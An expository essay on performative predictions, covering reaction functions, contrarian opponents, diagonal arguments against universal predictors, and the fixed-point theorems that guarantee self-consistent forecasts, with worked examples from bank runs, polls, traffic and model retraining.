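# Self-defeating predictions and the proposed escapes: randomization, limited precision and fixed points

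## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-defeating prediction comes out false because people heard it and acted on it, while a self-fulfilling prediction comes out true for the same reason. Machine learning researchers now call both performative predictions, a term for any prediction that changes the chance of what it predicts. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how much these effects damage forecasting. If a forecaster knows exactly how her audience will react to anything she might publish, is there always a forecast that will still be right once they have read it?

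The best-known case is a hypothetical bank run described by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National, a healthy American bank with plenty of liquid assets, is insolvent. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks such a run into its causal steps. The first depositor believes the rumour and withdraws her money. Her withdrawal makes a second depositor more likely to believe it, so he withdraws too, and their withdrawals alarm a third. Eventually the withdrawals cause the bank to fail, which makes the rumour true.

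A forecast can also cause its own failure. The economist Ludwig von Mises, in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, supposed that people learn in May that the current boom will not crash before December. They all try to sell before December, and the boom ends early.

### The reaction function

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, and the event has probability f(p) once everyone has read the announcement and acted on it. The function f is called the reaction function. An announcement p is a self-consistent prediction if f(p) = p, which means that it is still right after people have acted on it. Such a p is called a fixed point of f. On a graph of f(p) against p, the self-consistent predictions lie where the curve meets the diagonal. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses the same method for quantities such as prices,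 with a function that maps the published figure to the resulting one.

The simplest reaction function is flat. Merton's example was Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers publish about its return. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3 regardless of the weather report, then f(p) = 0.3 for every p, and 0.3 is the only self-consistent prediction. Most ordinary forecasting theory assumes this case.

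A bank run has a rising reaction function f. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 0.05 as long as the published probability of failure is 0.2 or less, because few depositors will move their savings over so small a risk. Between 0.2 and 0.8, a higher published probability causes more withdrawals, and f rises linearly from 0.05 to 0.95. Above 0.8, everyone who is going to run is already running, and f stays at 0.95. This function has three self-consistent predictions: 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The middle one is unstable. If the forecaster announces 0.55 instead, the true chance becomes 0.575. If she corrects her forecast to 0.575, the chance rises to about 0.61, and further corrections take her to 0.95. Either 0.05 or 0.95 would be accurate if she published it, and the bank's survival largely depends on which she picks.

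*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route clogs up. Suppose instead that an app publishes the probability p that the main road will jam after a big concert, and that enough drivers stay away in response to give a falling reaction function, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the app publishes 0, the true probability of a jam is 0.9. If the forecaster therefore publishes 0.9, the true probability drops to 0.45, and if she then publishes 0.45, it rises to 0.675. The corrections shrink each time and converge on 0.6, where f(0.6) = 0.6. A forecaster who allows for the drivers' reaction can therefore publish 0.6 and be right, even though the naive forecast of 0.9 defeats itself.

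The direction of the reaction depends on what the audience does with the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. They also describe American school districts that predict which pupils may fail to graduate in order to help them, so there a falling reaction is the purpose of the prediction. Mises pointed out that the same promise of success can work both ways, since some people relax when they hear it and others work harder.

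### The contrarian

In the standard hard case, the contrarian, the fall is sudden. The event happens if the announced probability is below 0.5 and does not happen otherwise. A person who reads forecasts of her own choices and spitefully does the opposite would behave this way, and so would a computer program a couple of lines long.

No probability the forecaster announces can be correct. If she announces 0.3, the event is certain to happen, so the right number was 1. If she announces 0.9, the event is certain not to happen, so the right number was 0. Announcing 0.5 is also wrong, because 0.5 is not below 0.5, so the event does not happen and the right number was again 0. In general, the function f takes only the values 0 and 1, so only 0 or 1 could be self-consistent, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The graph of f jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

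The forecaster fails even if she has the program's full text and knows for certain what will follow from each announcement she could make. Once she has settled on a wrong prediction to publish, she can even write the correct one in a private notebook.

The contrarian case differs from the concert traffic case in that its f has a jump. Palacio-Vera's model helps explain where such jumps come from. It contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a jam. Each hermit switches actions when the share of other people she expects to take the same action reaches her threshold. If a forecast sets everyone's expectations and the thresholds are spread out, a slightly higher forecast makes a few more hermits switch, so f slopes gently down. If all the hermits share one threshold, they switch together and f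 drops abruptly.

### The contrarian and the liar

The contrarian resembles the ancient puzzle of the sentence "This sentence is false." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives the contradiction in two steps. If the sentence is true, things are as it describes, so it is false. If it is false, things are again as it describes, so it is true. Since every sentence is assumed to be either true or false, this one is both.

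Some people reply that "This sentence is false" is neither true nor false. This does not resolve the variant "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is also not true. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 has the same problem, because the contrarian's rule treats 0.5 like any higher probability.

A version with two speakers in the same encyclopedia entry is closer still. Max claims that what Agnes says is true, and Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. Max is like the forecaster, who is trying to match the outcome, and Agnes is like the contrarian. The contradiction comes from a loop with one reversal in it, even though neither speaker refers to himself or herself.

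A loop without the reversal leads to no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence is true". The corresponding reaction function makes an event happen exactly when the announced probability is 0.5 or more. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both self-consistent, and the forecaster's difficulty is choosing between them.

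The comparison fails because the contrarian case involves time and causation, and the liar sentence doesn't. The liar sentence raises a question about truth at a single moment. Nothing happens between the sentence and its truth value, so the contradiction must come from some principle of logic or of truth. In the contrarian case, the forecaster announces 0.3 on Monday, the event happens on Tuesday, and she was wrong. That produces a contradiction only if someone also claims that her announcements are always right, and then that claim must be rejected. Because the announcement affects the outcome causally, people can also intervene, for instance by keeping the forecast secret until the event is over, but they can't do anything similar to the liar sentence.

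### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern devoted a chapter of *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), his book on economic forecasting, to the effects and uses of forecasts. According to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern made several arguments against economic prediction and contradicted himself in the process. He thought economic data were too scarce and too mixed for statistical inference, and business cycles too irregular for anything beyond loose laws. He also argued that consumers who hear a forecast form expectations and, by acting on them, make the forecast false, whereas stars do not react to astronomers' predictions.

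The jam forecast of 0.6 is correct because of the reactions it causes. This disproves the boldest version of the self-defeat claim, quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that for a broad class of reactions without jumps, there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it.

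But Morgenstern's example of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, was more convincing. Suppose a newspaper printed a firm forecast of where Holmes would get off the train. Holmes would know that Moriarty had read it, so he would act like the contrarian and get off somewhere else. Morgenstern added that having more than two people makes the problem much worse. For a published forecast, more people can instead make the problem easier, since a large crowd with varied thresholds may react smoothly, while a single opponent switches abruptly.

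Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" twenty years later, mainly to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of unions as supposed strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little way to earn a living except strikebreaking. Merton mentioned the opposite kind, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but did not pursue it. Biggs also leaves it out, for lack of space, and remarks that it has attracted little attention.

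In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls naming the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", because the oracle's prophecy in the legend helps to bring about its own fulfilment. For a time he believed that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones, much as Merton held it to be peculiar to human affairs. He gave up the idea because expectations often help to produce what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. The two-line contrarian program is a simpler counterexample, since it has no beliefs or social life and still defeats every forecast it reads.

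### Calibration, scoring rules and oracle AI

Calibration is a common test of a forecaster. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines a forecaster of yes-or-no events as calibrated if the event happens in a share v of the cases to which she gives probability v. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30% rain. A forecaster who repeats any one number against the contrarian fails this test badly, because the event then happens every time or never.

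Passing the test means less when forecasts influence outcomes. If a forecaster announces a 0.95 chance of failure for each of a hundred banks like the one above, about 95 will fail, and her record will look excellent. Had she announced 0.05, about five would have failed, and her record would have looked just as good. Perdomo notes that someone who sees only the data might conclude that such a forecaster has no influence on events and is simply very good. Merton had similarly complained that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

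Biggs proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If every recorded announcement was 0.95, we can observe only one point on the reaction function, and we need an experiment or a lucky accident to observe the others. Psychologists have run such experiments in schools. They picked pupils at random, told the teachers that these pupils had unusual promise, and compared their results with those of their classmates at the end of the year.

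A second tool is the proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts that is highest on average for reporting one's true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The standard example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is a penalty, so lower is better: the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the penalty she expects is

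q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on her report, so she does best by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. With q = 0.7, an honest report gives her an average penalty of 0.21, and an exaggerated 0.9 gives her 0.25. If her report moves the outcome, however, f(p) replaces q, both terms change with p, and the argument for honesty no longer holds. Against the contrarian, the lowest penalty she can get is 0.25, by announcing 0.5. She would get the same penalty for announcing 0.5 about a fair coin, even though the contrarian is deterministic.

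The same proviso applies to oracle AI, a system designed only to answer questions and not to act. The design appeals because a system with no hands, accounts or tools looks easier to keep safe. But people read its answers and act on them, and other programs may too, so the system faces a reaction function, as any public forecaster does. Suppose its developers train it on the Brier score and then ask it, in public, whether the bank above will fail. The answers 0.05 and 0.95 have the same expected penalty, 0.0475, so the score does not favour the answer that makes the bank likely to survive.

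## Why no public predictor can always be right

The contrarian beats the forecaster because it sees her forecast. Keeping the forecast secret can also fail when she is predicting a computer program, because some programs can compute her prediction without seeing it. The proof is by diagonalization, the method Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

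### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone writes a predictor, P, which is itself a program. P takes the text of any program, stops after a finite time and announces 0 or 1. Whenever the program it is examining prints 0 or 1, P's announcement matches. Now write a second program, D, that does three things:

1. D produces a copy of its own text.
2. D runs P on that text and waits for the announcement.
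3. D prints 1 if P announces 0, and prints 0 if P announces 1.

Because P always stops, D always prints a digit, and it is never the digit that P predicts. So no program can correctly predict every program.

Step 1 is possible because a program can obtain its own text, as the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 in a result now called Kleene's recursion theorem. The program stores instructions for rebuilding its text, since a text that contained a complete copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. The construction starts with a template that has a blank in it: "Take the text in these brackets: [blank]. Copy that text into its own blank. Run P on the result and print the other digit." Filling the blank with the template itself completes the program. When the program runs, it copies the template into the template's blank, which reproduces the program's exact text, and passes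 that text to P.

Adding a step that reverses P's answer whenever P detects a program like D doesn't fix P. A D built from the revised P runs that step too, then prints the opposite of the final answer.

P also cannot predict D by running it, because D would run P, which would run D again. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same loop in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. If both players are programs with access to each other's source code, and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A predictor stuck in this loop makes no false announcement about D because it never makes an announcement.

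Predicting probabilities instead of digits doesn't remove the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a program that queries an oracle about whether the program's chance of printing 1 is above one half, and prints the opposite of the answer. Either answer is wrong, because a yes makes the chance 0 and a no makes it 1.

### Why more computing power does not help

Suppose P always stops within a million steps. D takes slightly more than a million, because it has to run P and then reverse the answer. A predictor with two million steps can predict this D by running it. But applying the same recipe to the second predictor produces a slower D that this predictor gets wrong. Giving a predictor more time always lets it predict more programs, but there are always some it can't predict.

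Suppose a predictor had a device that solves Turing's problem and can tell whether any ordinary program will stop. It could predict every ordinary program by first checking that the program stops and then running it. An ordinary program couldn't copy the predictor's calculation, because it has no such device. But as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a machine with a halting device cannot in general predict another machine that has one. And if the predictor publishes its answers, the two-line contrarian beats it without the device, by reading the answer and doing the opposite.

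Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes the argument without relying on computation. He represents a predictor by two functions of the universe's whole history, one for the question it considers and one for its yes-or-no answer. No such predictor can predict everything, even in a finite universe without chaos, and even if it can compute more than any Turing machine or send signals faster than light. The simplest thing it cannot predict is the opposite of its own answer, because it would need a question to which it answers yes exactly when it answers no. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael suggests a similar puzzle in ordinary words, which is to ask a supposed oracle whether its answer to this very question will be "no".

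### Two formal versions from 2026

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn the program argument into a proposed laboratory experiment. A deterministic predictor receives a complete description of the experiment and must forecast one bit of the result by a fixed deadline. A controller inside the experiment obtains the same description by Kleene's method, runs the predictor on it, and then adjusts the apparatus to produce the other result. In the optical version, a single photon passes through an interferometer and reaches one of two detectors. The controller chooses the detector by choosing between two phase settings. In ideal conditions each setting determines the photon's destination with certainty, so the predictor's failure does not depend on quantum randomness.

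The theorem assumes that the experiment can run the predictor on its own description and that the forecast can reach a control setting before the final measurement. Wani and colleagues propose blocking that route in machines that need reliable predictions of their own behaviour. Such a machine could still log the description of its current run or use it to set up later runs.

In July 2026, the computer scientist Tom Altman attempted a more ambitious result in *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*. He considers a numbered list of machines, each of which accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length. A successful predictor of their rejections would be a computable procedure that takes any number i and produces a machine that accepts exactly the strings machine i rejects, or accepts nothing if machine i rejects everything. Altman's theorem is that no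 such procedure exists. To prove it, he assumes that one does, alters the machines it produces so that each accepts one extra string, and uses Kleene's theorem to find a machine on the list that would have to accept certain strings exactly when it rejects them.

The theorem makes two assumptions that cannot both hold. The first is that the list is an "acceptable numbering", meaning it covers all programs in an orderly enough way for Kleene's theorem to apply. Any such list includes programs that run forever. The second is that every machine on the list stops on every string of its assigned length. But if they all stop, the predictor is easy to write, because it can run machine i on each of its finitely many strings and reverse the results.

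In August, Altman posted a rewrite, *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* (2026), with a new proof of the impossibility theorem that does not rely on Kleene's theorem. The new proof shows only that no machine accepts exactly the strings it rejects. A different machine may still accept exactly those strings. Both versions conclude that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This conclusion does not follow, because it requires the stronger claim that no family of machines can do the predicting.

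### The four premises

The argument against a public predictor that is always right needs four premises. Each proposed escape denies one of them.

1. *The predictor gives one definite answer.* A predictor that sometimes answers at random denies this. Without randomness, a forecaster who faces the contrarian every day cannot even be calibrated.
2. *The system that settles the outcome reads the answer exactly and in time.* Hiding the answer until the event is over denies this, and so does blurring, where the system reads the number with a small random error.
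3. *That system may react by any rule, including one with a jump.* If only continuous reactions are possible, as in the concert traffic example, some forecast is always self-consistent.
4. *Success means an exact match between the answer and the outcome.* A predictor who may answer with a range denies this, as does one who answers a different question, such as what would happen if people took a particular action.

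The opponent's freedom to react by any rule matters more than the number of possible answers. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky derives the liar paradox, Turing's result and several others from a single scheme that he takes from the mathematician William Lawvere. To apply the scheme to prediction, suppose the predictor announces y and the outcome is then α(y), where α is the opponent's rule. The announcement is right only if α(y) = y, so the predictor is always wrong if α has no fixed point. If the possible answers are 0 and 1, the opponent can use a rule that swaps them, which has no fixed point.

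Adding a third answer, such as "cannot say", doesn't help the predictor, because the opponent can respond to that as well. For any set of two or more answers, some rule has no fixed point. But Yanofsky adds that fewer rules are allowed if they must respect some further structure on the set. For probabilities between 0 and 1, one such requirement is that nearby announcements lead to nearby outcomes, which excludes the contrarian's rule.

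### Scriven's unpredictable person

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought an argument of this kind showed that some human choices are impossible to predict. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) gives the example of an insurer who refuses a driver collision cover because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, so he drives more carefully, and the insurer's belief defeats itself even though nobody announced it.

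Scriven then removes even this hint. Suppose a person chooses rationally between two or more options, and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he gets. He also knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what they imply. If the data implied that he would choose one option, he would know it and choose another. So, Scriven argues, the data either imply nothing about his choice or contain a mistake. He considered this stronger than the familiar point that publishing a forecast can spoil it, because here the prediction cannot be made even in secret.

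One objection is that if we really knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment. Someone guesses at random whether the person will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and each time the person turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the person has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that the psychologist would have made.

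In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the defier can both finish their calculations. They allowed that both might have perfect data and make no errors, but saw no reason to think that both could finish. The predictor has to work out what the defier will calculate, and the defier has to repeat the predictor's calculation. Suppose each needs an hour more computing time than the other has. If the predictor has ten hours, the defier needs eleven, but then the predictor needs twelve, so no pair of times is enough for both.

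If only the predictor finishes calculating, the defier never learns the prediction, so it can come true. If the predictor doesn't finish, he fails for lack of computing time, and a predictor with more time might have succeeded. Scriven could instead give the defier unlimited time, but then the predictor may have it too, and each could wait for the other forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

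They conclude that every predictor has some defier it cannot predict, and that this is weaker than Scriven's claim that some defier is unpredictable for everyone. The program argument supports them, because each D is built to defeat one particular P, and a predictor with more time can predict it. Scriven's conclusion also conflates data that don't imply an answer with a predictor that can't announce the answer correctly. The text of D fully determines what D will print, so the data do imply an answer, even though P cannot announce it correctly.

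This result changes when the prediction is published, because a defier who hears it doesn't have to calculate it. The same person can therefore defy any predictor who has to tell him the answer first, and the objection about computing time doesn't apply.

### Predicting a device and telling it

Ismael gives the example of a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when fed the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". If a predictor has to feed the box its prediction, more data and faster computers can't make the prediction right, because it always comes before the flash and helps to cause it.

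Yet the box is very easy to predict. Anyone who sees someone feed it the word "green" knows that it will flash red. The predictor can know this too, as long as she doesn't have to feed the box her final prediction. Scriven himself noticed that a person with n options can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong at once. If someone can only turn left or right, and one predictor tells him he will turn left while another tells him he will turn right, one of them will be correct.

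Philosophers have mostly discussed such devices because of a puzzle about determinism. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and can calculate everything that will happen. If this intelligence lived inside the universe and had to feed its prediction to the box, it seems that the prediction would have to be both right and wrong.

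Ismael replies that determinism does not imply that anything inside the universe could have this knowledge. No matter how many past events a predictor knows about, she also needs to know that nothing else will interfere. According to relativity, light or matter that has not yet had time to reach her can still arrive in time to affect the event she is predicting.

This explains why nobody could predict everything, but predicting the box doesn't require predicting everything. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a similar point against philosophers who blame imprecise measurements. A device whose lever works anywhere within a wide range would be predictable from slightly inaccurate data, but would still defeat any prediction fed into it. Dorst prefers to explain the puzzle through the view that laws of nature merely summarise everything that ever happens, including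 the future. If so, knowing the laws already involves knowing something about what the device will do.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle needs no theory of physics. Nobody can correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing the prediction makes you choose something else. Such a prediction would be a contradiction whether or not the universe is deterministic. Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but would still like an explanation of why. For forecasting, it is enough to know that three conditions cannot all hold: the prediction is correct, a device receives it, and that device always does the opposite of what is predicted. In practice, the prediction usually turns out to be wrong.

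### Voters who react to a poll

Some critics thought that Scriven's argument hardly mattered to social science, which usually studies groups. Herbert Simon had already shown that a pollster can often allow for voters' reactions to a forecast and publish one that remains correct. Scriven replied that Simon's result fails if the reaction changes abruptly at some point, and that an obvious point for this in an election is 50%, where the predicted winner changes.

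Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Voters making up 5% of the electorate support her only as a gesture and don't want her to win, so they desert her if a poll puts her above 50%. She gets 47% after any forecast above 50% and 52% after any other forecast, so no published forecast can be right. If the group were only 1% of the electorate, a forecast of 51% would be correct, because she would lose their votes and still win with 51%. These voters change their votes because of what they learn from the poll about how others will vote, not to prove the pollster wrong.

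## Fixed-point theorems and the condition of continuity

If a bloc of voters deserts a candidate as soon as a poll puts her above 50%, the pollster may have no correct forecast to publish. At least one correct forecast would always exist if voters' reactions changed only gradually with the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for election polls the same year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

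### Private and public predictions

Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a forecaster who can make correct private predictions, which she keeps to herself, can also make correct public ones. As Palacio-Vera explains, their model describes the market for an ordinary commodity, where suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect.

Suppose the price of wheat will be 15 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. If they expect 12 and nobody publishes a forecast, the price will be 9, so 9 is the correct private prediction. If a forecaster publishes 9 and every farmer believes her, they plant less and the price is 10.50. If she publishes 10 instead, the price is 15 − 5 = 10, and her forecast is correct.

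Now suppose the farmers only half believe her, and expect a price midway between her forecast and their original 12. The correct public forecast is then 9.60. If she wrongly assumes that they believe her completely and publishes 10, the price will be 9.50. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster needs to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe her, so a correct public prediction may exist without anyone learning what it is.

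Simon's paper dealt with two effects of polls. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the predicted winner, and in an underdog effect they move towards the predicted loser. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a poll, and loses a quarter of a point for every point the poll's forecast is above 50%. If the published forecast were 60%, she would get 57.5%. If it were 58%, she would lose two points and the forecast would be exactly right. If she instead gained a fifth of a point for every point above 50% because of a bandwagon effect, the correct forecast would be 62.5%.

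Real polls may need much smaller adjustments. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, cites a review of research on polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on who won, although it could not rule out a small one.

Rochberg also reprints Grunberg and Modigliani's own conclusion, where they say they have refuted only the claim that people's reactions must falsify every public prediction. They had not shown that anyone could make correct private predictions, and they thought the main difficulties of social forecasting lay in making them.

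According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in his 1961 paper on rational expectations. His theory assumes that people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economist's own model. In such a model, everyone already expects a self-consistent outcome, so publishing the forecast changes nothing. Modigliani and Simon both disliked this theory.

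### The proof for a single probability

For a yes-or-no event, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem from school calculus. A continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other must be zero somewhere between them.

Let f be a continuous reaction function, and let g(p) = f(p) − p, which is the amount by which the true chance exceeds the announced one. Since f(0) and f(1) are probabilities, g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. If g(0) = 0, then 0 is self-consistent, and if g(1) = 0, then 1 is. Otherwise g(0) is positive and g(1) is negative, so because g is continuous, it equals zero at some p between 0 and 1, where f(p) = p.

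Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The reader draws a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, then marks a point for f(0) on the left side and one for f(1) on the right. Any line that joins the two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

The contrarian's function is discontinuous at p = 0.5. When p is just below 0.5, the true chance exceeds the announced one by slightly more than 0.5. At p = 0.5, it falls short by 0.5, so the difference g jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

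Continuity is sufficient for a self-consistent prediction but not necessary, as Grunberg and Modigliani pointed out. A jump in f, the function from the published prediction to the outcome, can rule out a self-consistent prediction only if it goes from above the diagonal to below it, which an upward jump can't do. Suppose a bank's depositors all run as soon as the published probability of failure reaches 0.5, and the chance of failure then jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. A published prediction of either 0.05 or 0.95 would be correct.

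### Many outcomes at once

Forecasts often cover more than two outcomes. A travel app might publish the share of visitors who will go to each of three beaches. Each share is at least 0 and the three add up to 1, so every forecast corresponds to a point in a triangle. The reaction function maps each point of the triangle to a point in the same triangle. The intermediate value theorem no longer applies, because a path in a triangle can go around a point instead of through it.

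Brouwer's theorem, which L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910, covers this case. Any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set of finite dimension to itself has a fixed point. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. A ring is not convex, and rotating it slightly is a continuous function with no fixed point, because every point moves. The set of possible forecasts for any finite list of outcomes is convex, because any weighted average of two lists of probabilities is also a list of probabilities.

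Suppose the three beaches attract base shares of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.24, each reduced by a fifth of that beach's published share because some people avoid crowds. The base shares add up to 1.2 and the deductions always add up to 0.2, so the resulting shares add up to 1. The forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is self-consistent. For the first beach, for example, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

### Kakutani's theorem and the contrarian

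In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to cover reactions that are not uniquely determined by the forecast. People who are indifferent between two actions might do either, so the forecaster may know only a set F(p) of probabilities that the event could have after she announces p. A forecast p is then self-consistent if it belongs to F(p).

As stated in *A few good choices* (2025), the theorem again requires the possible forecasts to form a closed, bounded, convex set. It then guarantees such a p if F meets two conditions. First, F(p) must be nonempty and convex for every p, so if it contains 0 and 1, it also contains every number between them. Second, F must be upper hemicontinuous. For bounded sets like these, this means roughly that if a sequence of announcements approaches p, and a sequence of possible reactions to them approaches q, then q must be a possible reaction to p.

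For the contrarian, the event is certain when the announcement is just below 0.5, so by the second condition F(0.5) must contain 1. The event is impossible when the announcement is just above 0.5, so F(0.5) must also contain 0. By the first condition, F(0.5) must then contain every number from 0 to 1. On the graph, these values form a vertical line that fills the gap at the jump and crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so 0.5 is self-consistent.

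But the original contrarian still defeats a forecast of 0.5, because under its rule the event does not happen when the forecast is 0.5. Kakutani's theorem applies only to a different opponent, one that is free to act randomly when it hears exactly 0.5. Even then, the forecast is correct only if the opponent happens to make the event occur with probability 0.5, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

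Some opponents have a reason to be flexible at the threshold. In Matching Pennies, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails gains nothing by choosing either side, so any mixture of the two is a rational response. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. The two-line program has no such flexibility, because its programmer has already decided what it does at 0.5.

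### Correcting a forecast repeatedly

Suppose a museum publishes the probability that it will be full on Saturday, and its visitors' reaction function is f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. Solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p gives a self-consistent prediction of 0.5. A forecaster who doesn't know the function might publish 0.6, discover that the true chance was 0.46, publish that the next week, and continue in this way. Her first four forecasts would be 0.6, 0.46, 0.516 and 0.494, rounded to three places. Each error is 0.4 times the previous one and on the opposite side, so her forecasts converge to 0.5.

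Now suppose the visitors react more strongly, with f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, except that values above 1 are set to 1 and values below 0 are set to 0. The self-consistent prediction is again 0.5, because 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. If she starts from 0.6, however, her corrections are 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, and each error is now one and a half times the previous one. The next correction takes her to 1, and after that the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although the function is continuous and a correct forecast exists.

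Whether repeated correction converges depends on the slope of f. If a change in the announcement always changes f by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change, repeated correction converges to the same answer from any starting point. Mathematicians call such a function a contraction, and the general result is Banach's fixed-point theorem. Continuity alone does not limit how steep f can be, so it does not guarantee convergence.

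The philosopher Roger Buck overlooked this distinction. He took the 1954 theorem to mean that a correct public prediction is possible provided the series of corrected predictions converges. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Their forecaster solves the equation first and then publishes once. With the second group of museum visitors, she could publish 0.5 on the first Saturday and be right, even though starting from 0.6 and replacing each forecast with the last observed chance would never have led to 0.5.

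Smaller corrections can help the forecasts converge. If the forecaster moves only halfway from her last forecast to the observed chance, her forecasts for the second group go from 0.6 to 0.475 and then to about 0.506, converging quickly. Palacio-Vera found something similar when the audience does the correcting. In a population of only hermits, behaviour swings back and forth forever if everyone fully corrects last period's error, but the swings die out if they correct only part of it.

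Machine learning engineers often face the same problem when they retrain a model on recent data, because its earlier predictions may have influenced those data. A bank might retrain its model of loan defaults on borrowers whose interest rates depended on the previous version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2020 theorem giving conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single model. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the training penalty, and γ how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most that ratio. With a ratio of 0.4, as with the first museum, five rounds remove about 99% of the distance. If any one of the theorem's three assumptions fails, convergence is no longer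 guaranteed.

### Finding the answer when corrections fail

A forecaster who knows f can approximate a self-consistent prediction by bisection, even if repeated corrections would not converge. She starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and calculates f at the midpoint. A self-consistent prediction lies in the upper half if the true chance there is above the announced one, and in the lower half if it is below. Repeating this on the chosen half, for ten halvings in all, leaves an interval shorter than 0.001. The method works for any continuous f, however steep.

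But she rarely knows f. When she announces 0.5, she observes only whether the event happened, not its probability. To estimate a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, she would need about a hundred comparable events with the same announcement and the same audience. The museum could collect those over two years of Saturdays if its visitors didn't change their habits, but a central bank forecasting a recession could not collect that many.

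Finding a fixed point becomes much harder when there are many outcomes, even for someone who can calculate f exactly. *Fine-Grained Liquid Democracy for Cumulative Ballots* (2022) applies Brouwer's theorem to voters whose choices depend on one another. It gives a method for finding an approximate fixed point when the functions have limited steepness, but the number of evaluations it needs can grow exponentially with the number of voters. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that any method that only evaluates the function needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

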